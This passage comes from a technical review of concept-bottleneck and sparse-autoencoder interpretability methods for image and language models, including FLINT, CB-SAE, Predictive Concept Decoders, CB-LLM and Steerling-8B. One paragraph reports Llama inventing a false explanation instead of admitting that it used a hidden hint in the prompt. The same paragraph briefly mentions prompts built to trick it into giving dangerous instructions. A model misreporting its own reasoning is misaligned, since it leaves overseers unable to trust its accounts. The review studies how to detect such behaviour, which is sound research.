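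LCBM offers some indirect evidence on whether different training runs find the same concepts. De Santis and colleagues trained it three times and measured how well its concepts matched human labels. On the task of adding two digits, the average F1 score was 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so each run must have found roughly the same ten digits. On birds, the score was 0.55 with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. This is much weaker evidence, because two runs could each match the human labels moderately well while differing greatly from each other.

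A simple, direct test would be to run two trained models on the same pictures, pair their concepts so that the activations correlate as strongly as possible, and report the average correlation. If the correlation were low after joint training, both explanations could still be right about their own networks, because each run produces a new predictor. Post-hoc training keeps the predictor frozen, so a low correlation there would mean two competing explanations of the same network, and a user would have no obvious reason to prefer either.

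### How much of the output the concepts can account for

Kůr and colleagues answer part of the question mathematically. They split a network into two parts, $f = q \circ h$, where $h$ computes a hidden layer's output and $q$ is the rest of the network. An encoder $E$ turns the hidden output into concepts, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the hidden output from them. They define three errors, each a root mean square distance over a chosen set of inputs.

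| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, RE | The hidden output $h(x)$ and its rebuilt version $D(E(h(x)))$ |
| Fidelity error, FE | The original prediction $f(x)$ and the prediction $q(D(E(h(x))))$ made from the rebuilt version |
| Model completeness error, MCE | The original prediction and the best prediction that any function could make from the concepts |

Their main result is

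$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L \cdot \text{RE},$$

where the Lipschitz constant $L$ is a limit on how much $q$ can magnify a change in its input. The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and applying $q$ is one of the functions that the completeness error considers. The second follows from the definition of $L$: if the reconstruction error is 0.5 and $L$ is 2, the fidelity error is at most 1.

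The second bound is valid but loose. Kůr and colleagues tested it on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using five methods of finding concepts. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound when they split the network just before its final layer, and about a tenth when they split it after the last group of convolutional layers. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output.

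A further bound limits the additivity error described earlier. That error is zero if $q$ and $D$ together form a linear function plus a constant. Otherwise it is at most

$$M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|E(h(x))\|^4},$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the gradient of $q \circ D$ can change. With a nonlinear decoder, the resulting limit on the total error was several hundred times the actual error, so it offers little practical assurance.

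How this framework applies depends on which model makes the prediction. When FLINT's interpreter or VisCoIN makes it, one can treat the concept layer as the hidden layer. The encoder and decoder then don't need to change anything, and all three errors are zero. They would be zero even if the concepts were class-exclusive or full of leaked information, so a perfect score is not evidence of a good explanation. The same treatment doesn't work for SENN if only its concepts count, because information from the image also reaches the output through its weights. It works for LCBM only if its embeddings count as part of its concepts.

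As noted earlier, the bound from reconstruction error doesn't apply when FLINT's interpreter explains a separate predictor. One could get a bound by treating the picture as the hidden layer, but then $q$ would be the entire predictor and $L$ would probably be very large. That bound would also concern the predictor's answer for the rebuilt picture, which is close to what VisCoIN's reclassification term controls.

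The completeness error is easier to apply because its definition needs no decoder. FLINT's output layer is one of the functions that could predict $f$ from the concepts, so the root mean square distance between the outputs of $f$ and $g$ is an upper limit on the error. Parekh and colleagues report only how often the two choose the same class, and this distance can't be calculated from that. Even a completeness error of zero would not establish faithfulness, because the definition allows any function of the activations. The leaked difference between sleeve activations of 0.9 and 0.7 would therefore qualify as a complete account of the class.

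The framework suggests a direct test of FLINT's predictor, which the FLINT experiments don't include. One could freeze the predictor, train a decoder to reconstruct the output of the last shared layer from the concepts, and run the predictor's final layers on that reconstruction. If the predictions stayed the same, the concepts would contain the information those layers need. Setting one concept to zero before decoding would then show whether the prediction depends on it.

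## Concept layers in large language and vision models

FLINT's largest experiment used 180 concepts and an image classifier that was practical to train many times. Large language models represent far more concepts, and retraining one to try an explanation method is rarely practical. Most researchers therefore fit concepts to a model that has already been trained. Their usual tool reconstructs a frozen network's hidden layer from concept activations, which is much of what the proposed test of FLINT's predictor requires.

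### Sparse autoencoders beside FLINT

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the standard form given by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, it takes the output $v$ of one hidden layer and computes

$$z = \sigma(E(v-b)), \qquad \hat v = Dz + b.$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero or keeps only the largest few. $z$ is much longer than $v$, and each of its entries is a concept activation. The matching column of $D$ is the direction the concept adds to the reconstruction $\hat v$. Training minimizes $\|v-\hat v\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, so a few concepts have to reproduce the layer.

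| | FLINT | Typical sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Model it reads | A predictor, usually trained at the same time | A frozen model |
| Concept functions | A network about three layers deep | One matrix and a simple nonlinear function |
| Number of concepts | 24 to 180 | Thousands or more |
| Sparsity | Entropy and $\ell_1$ penalties | An $\ell_1$ penalty or a fixed number of active concepts |
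| What the decoder rebuilds | The input picture | The hidden layer |
| Class output | A weighted sum, trained to agree with the predictor | None |

The autoencoder's loss does not measure how the model uses the hidden layer. A direction that varies a lot but barely affects the output counts for more in the squared error than one that varies little but determines the answer. Similarly, the sky counted for more than the beak in FLINT's pixel error.

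### Adding named concepts to an autoencoder

Kulkarni and colleagues tested how useful such concepts are. They trained an SAE with 65,536 concepts on a late layer of CLIP, a vision network trained to match pictures with captions, and scored every concept for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they assigned each concept the best-fitting word from a list and measured how closely the concept's activations across many pictures followed CLIP's matches between those pictures and that word. For steerability, they gave LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, a blank white picture, forced one concept to a high activation, and asked for a one-word description. They then compared the answer with the concept's assigned word.

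| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Of the SAE's concepts, 38.7% were above average for interpretability, 43.9% for steerability, and 18.8% for both. If the two scores were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average for both, so a concept that people can recognise is hardly more likely than others to control the output. Because the cutoffs are averages, these percentages don't measure how good the SAE is in absolute terms.

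The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 55.3% of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, its training dataset. These figures may understate its coverage, because each SAE concept receives only one word, even when near-synonyms would also fit.

The proposed remedy, CB-SAE, keeps the roughly 30,000 concepts with the best combined scores, deletes the others and adds a layer of named concepts that the remaining ones don't cover. Three losses train the new layer while the retained SAE stays frozen. The first restores the reconstruction that the deletions damaged. The second makes each named concept follow CLIP's estimate of how well its name fits the image. The third passes the reconstructed hidden layer back through the concept encoder and requires the encoder to produce the same estimates, so that the decoder learns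 to represent each concept in a form the encoder can detect.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three systems. The steerability average seems to be wrong, because they report a gain of 14.0% for one system, but the scores in their table give 7.0%. Using 7.0% would lower the average to 12.2%.

| Concepts scored | Interpretability | Steerability, all other concepts at zero |
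|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New named concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting the worst concepts. The retained concepts alone average 0.238 for interpretability, and adding the named ones raises this only to 0.244 while slightly lowering steerability. Removing the lowest scores always raises an average, so the named layer mainly adds coverage. It gives users concepts they asked for, which are easier to interpret than the ones the SAE found.

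An ordinary SAE also describes only one network. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained one shared dictionary on three frozen vision models, plus a private dictionary for each. The shared dictionary alone reduced squared reconstruction error by 54% compared with always predicting the average, and adding the private ones raised the reduction to 60%. Different networks apparently have a good deal in common, but their agreement is partly a product of training, because one of the losses favors activating the same shared concepts across models.

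### Predicting a language model's behaviour

An SAE has no counterpart to FLINT's output-fidelity loss. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a counterpart for a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each training example is a passage of web text cut into three 16-token segments (tokens are words or pieces of words).

1. Llama reads the first two segments.
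2. For each token of the middle segment, an encoder reads 4,096 numbers from one of Llama's hidden layers, scores 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 highest.
3. A decoder receives only these concepts and has to predict the third segment, one token at a time.

The decoder is a second copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights. If $a$ is the hidden-layer output and $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$ are the tokens of the last segment, the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$ train together to lower

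$$-\sum_t \log p_{\mathcal{D}}\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, \mathcal{E}(a)\big).$$

As in FLINT, the concepts have to carry enough information to predict an output. But the decoder learns from the real continuation of the text, which corresponds to training FLINT's interpreter on the true labels. Huang and colleagues expected better results from matching Llama's own probabilities, which is closer to output fidelity, but the interpretability of the concepts levelled off sooner.

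The path from concepts to answer is also much harder to follow than in FLINT. The decoder receives up to 256 concept activations from a 16-token segment and processes them with an entire language model. A reader can see which concepts the decoder received but can't directly see how much each one contributed.

Keeping only the top 16 creates a problem of its own. A concept that never reaches the top 16 receives no gradient from the prediction loss, so it tends to stay inactive. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts died in this way. The remedy is an auxiliary loss that looks for concepts that haven't been active in the last million tokens. For each hidden-layer output $a$, it takes the 500 such concepts that come closest to activating and pulls their encoder directions $w_i$ towards $a$:

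$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500}\sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a,$$

where $I$ is the set of those 500 concepts and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. With this loss, more than 90% of the concepts stayed active. FLINT's diversity term has the same purpose, but this loss singles out the unused concepts directly.

Huang and colleagues measured interpretability by generating a description of each concept and testing how well another model could predict the concept's activations from it. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, their concepts scored higher than those of SAEs trained on the same text. With more data, an SAE with 50 active concepts scored higher. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve Llama's output instead of its hidden layer, and the scores of these SAEs levelled off too. Predicting the output may be too easy to keep improving the concepts, while reconstructing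 the thousands of values in the hidden layer continues to provide detail to learn from. That would be a good reason to keep a reconstruction loss alongside output fidelity, as FLINT does.

After this stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user. This training left out the user's gender and age, but the decoder answered questions about them about as well as a decoder with access to the full hidden layer. A decoder given only the concepts of the best SAE did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together clearly mattered here. Joint training had made little measurable difference to FLINT, but it also changed FLINT's predictor, whereas Llama stays fixed.

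The decoder sometimes reports information that Llama doesn't. When Huang and colleagues hid the answer to a question about prime numbers in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", Llama tended to invent a clever calculation when asked how it had found the answer. The decoder was much more likely to mention the hint, though it did best with the concept bottleneck removed. Removing the bottleneck also helped with one type of prompt designed to trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, making the decoder recognise the request more than three times as often. In these cases, the bottleneck's 16 concepts per token left out information that the hidden layer contained.

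Tracing answers back to the concepts gives mixed evidence. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for many harmless prompts too. The evidence is better for Llama's tendency to call 9.11 larger than 9.9. Concepts for dates were among the most active in over 90% of such comparisons, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing Llama's date-related neurons, which supports the link between these concepts and the error.

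### CB-LLM

All these methods use concepts to describe a model that works without them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) makes the concepts part of the model. For text classification, its system, CB-LLM, prompts ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, 208 to 476 in total depending on the dataset. A separate sentence-similarity model then scores how well each concept fits each training text. The language model and a concept layer train together to reproduce these scores. Afterwards, a sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept activations alone, with negative ones set to zero.

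The table compares CB-LLM with an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same language model, RoBERTa. "Corrected" refers to an extra step that edits the concept scores before training.

| Dataset | Classes | CB-LLM | CB-LLM, corrected | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 2 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 4 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
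| DBpedia | 14 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes almost the whole gap, but it uses the class labels to do so. It sets a concept's score to zero for every text outside the class for which ChatGPT proposed that concept. If ChatGPT lists "trade between countries" under business news, a world-news article about trade sanctions has a target of zero for that concept. The layer therefore learns many concepts for each class, but each concept is exclusive to one class, a failure that FLINT's designers worked to avoid. A concept's activation can identify the class even if the concept's name describes the text poorly. The uncorrected results, 0.9 to 5.0 points below ordinary RoBERTa, are a fairer estimate of how much performance is lost by using concepts with independent meanings.

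### Steerling-8B and its residual

Generating text requires many more concepts than sorting news into four topics. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 labelled concepts and about 100,000 that it learns without labels. This diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens and can predict several at once. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a concept module between the model's last hidden layer and its output.

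The module splits the final hidden state $h$ into three parts,

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a sum of learned vectors, one for each labelled concept, weighted by the concepts' activations. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over the unlabelled concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output is linear, so the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual.

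The equation would hold exactly even if the concept vectors were random, because the residual always makes up the difference. The residual also lets information bypass the concepts. Whether the model relies on the concepts for its predictions depends on the training losses and on how small the residual's influence becomes.

Four losses train the model together with the module:

- **Language modelling:** the usual error in predicting hidden tokens.
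- **Concepts:** an automatic annotator labels passages, not single tokens. If a concept's activation at token $t$ is $k_t$, the model's estimate that it occurs somewhere in the passage is $1 - \prod_t (1-k_t)$, and the loss compares this with the label.
- **Reconstruction:** the unlabelled concepts learn to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the correct labelled concepts.
- **Independence:** a penalty on the covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ discourages the two groups from carrying the same information.

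Steerling needs no output-fidelity loss because it has no separate predictor. Late in training, each token is limited to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts, which replaces a sparsity penalty. Guide Labs also randomly drop the residual during training and, part of the time, replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones to limit leakage. In a smaller test model, phasing out this replacement early did not hurt language ability, but the tokens each concept promoted matched its name much less closely, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

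Guide Labs report that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to token scores in the released model, and the later report gives 87.6%. Both figures include the unlabelled concepts. The formula adds absolute values, so opposing contributions don't cancel. For example, if the labelled concepts add 10 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 95%, even though their net effect on the score is the same as the residual's. The contributions also have the same softmax ambiguity as FLINT's relevances.

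Removing the residual is a more direct test. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. Training a smaller model without it from the start lowered performance much more. That model's accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with the residual. Perhaps the residual matters most early in training, while the concepts are still poor. Guide Labs judged the loss in accuracy too large and kept the residual.

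A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the labelled concepts any causal effect. The steering tests partly answer this objection. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden layers and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept. The average rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, but about a third of the concepts never activated in the module at any strength. Further training, which included practice at responding to such changes, raised the average to 1.25, though a comparison with and without the practice suggests that most of this further rise came from the rest of the training. Many of the labelled vectors therefore affect what the model writes, but this doesn't establish that they play the same role without intervention.

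Some of the unlabelled concepts are easy to recognise too. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples including British spelling, broken text encoding and the word "you" across six languages.

It is hard to isolate how much the concept module reduces performance. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). All four used at least twice as much computation as Steerling, and they also differ in data and design. In a controlled comparison, Guide Labs trained much smaller models with and without the module and found a small shift in how performance improves with computation, with no sign of a growing penalty. The models with the module improve more steeply, and the fitted curves even imply that they would have a lower error than ordinary models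 given unlimited computation. Guide Labs attribute part of this steeper improvement to the module's burden on the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with only 4% in Steerling. These experiments therefore can't establish how the module affects performance at Steerling's size.

Steerling's concept module comes after all of its transformer layers, so even a perfect module would explain only the final step. Guide Labs doesn't claim to make the transformer layers understandable. Ranjbar and colleagues note that many concept-based text models also have a single concept stage near the output.

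### Reading the neurons directly

Adding a concept layer makes most sense if a network's own units are unreadable. Researchers have generally thought that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and SAEs became popular as a way to separate them. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), where he estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. His estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so one neuron can count as two concepts. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

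If these findings hold widely, they weaken the case for adding a layer just to obtain readable units. Neurons are already part of the computation, so an explanation based on them doesn't need a second model, whose outputs might differ from those of the first. It also doesn't need a reconstruction or a residual to account for what the reconstruction misses.

Despite these findings, there are still other reasons to use a concept layer. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a prediction may depend on many of them even if each has a clear function. A small, sparse concept layer could reduce the number of units to examine. Labelled layers such as Steerling's also let a user choose the concepts in advance. Both findings concern language models, so researchers would have to repeat the work on image classifiers like FLINT's, perhaps by running FLINT's survey on the predictor's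 own neurons alongside the learned concepts.
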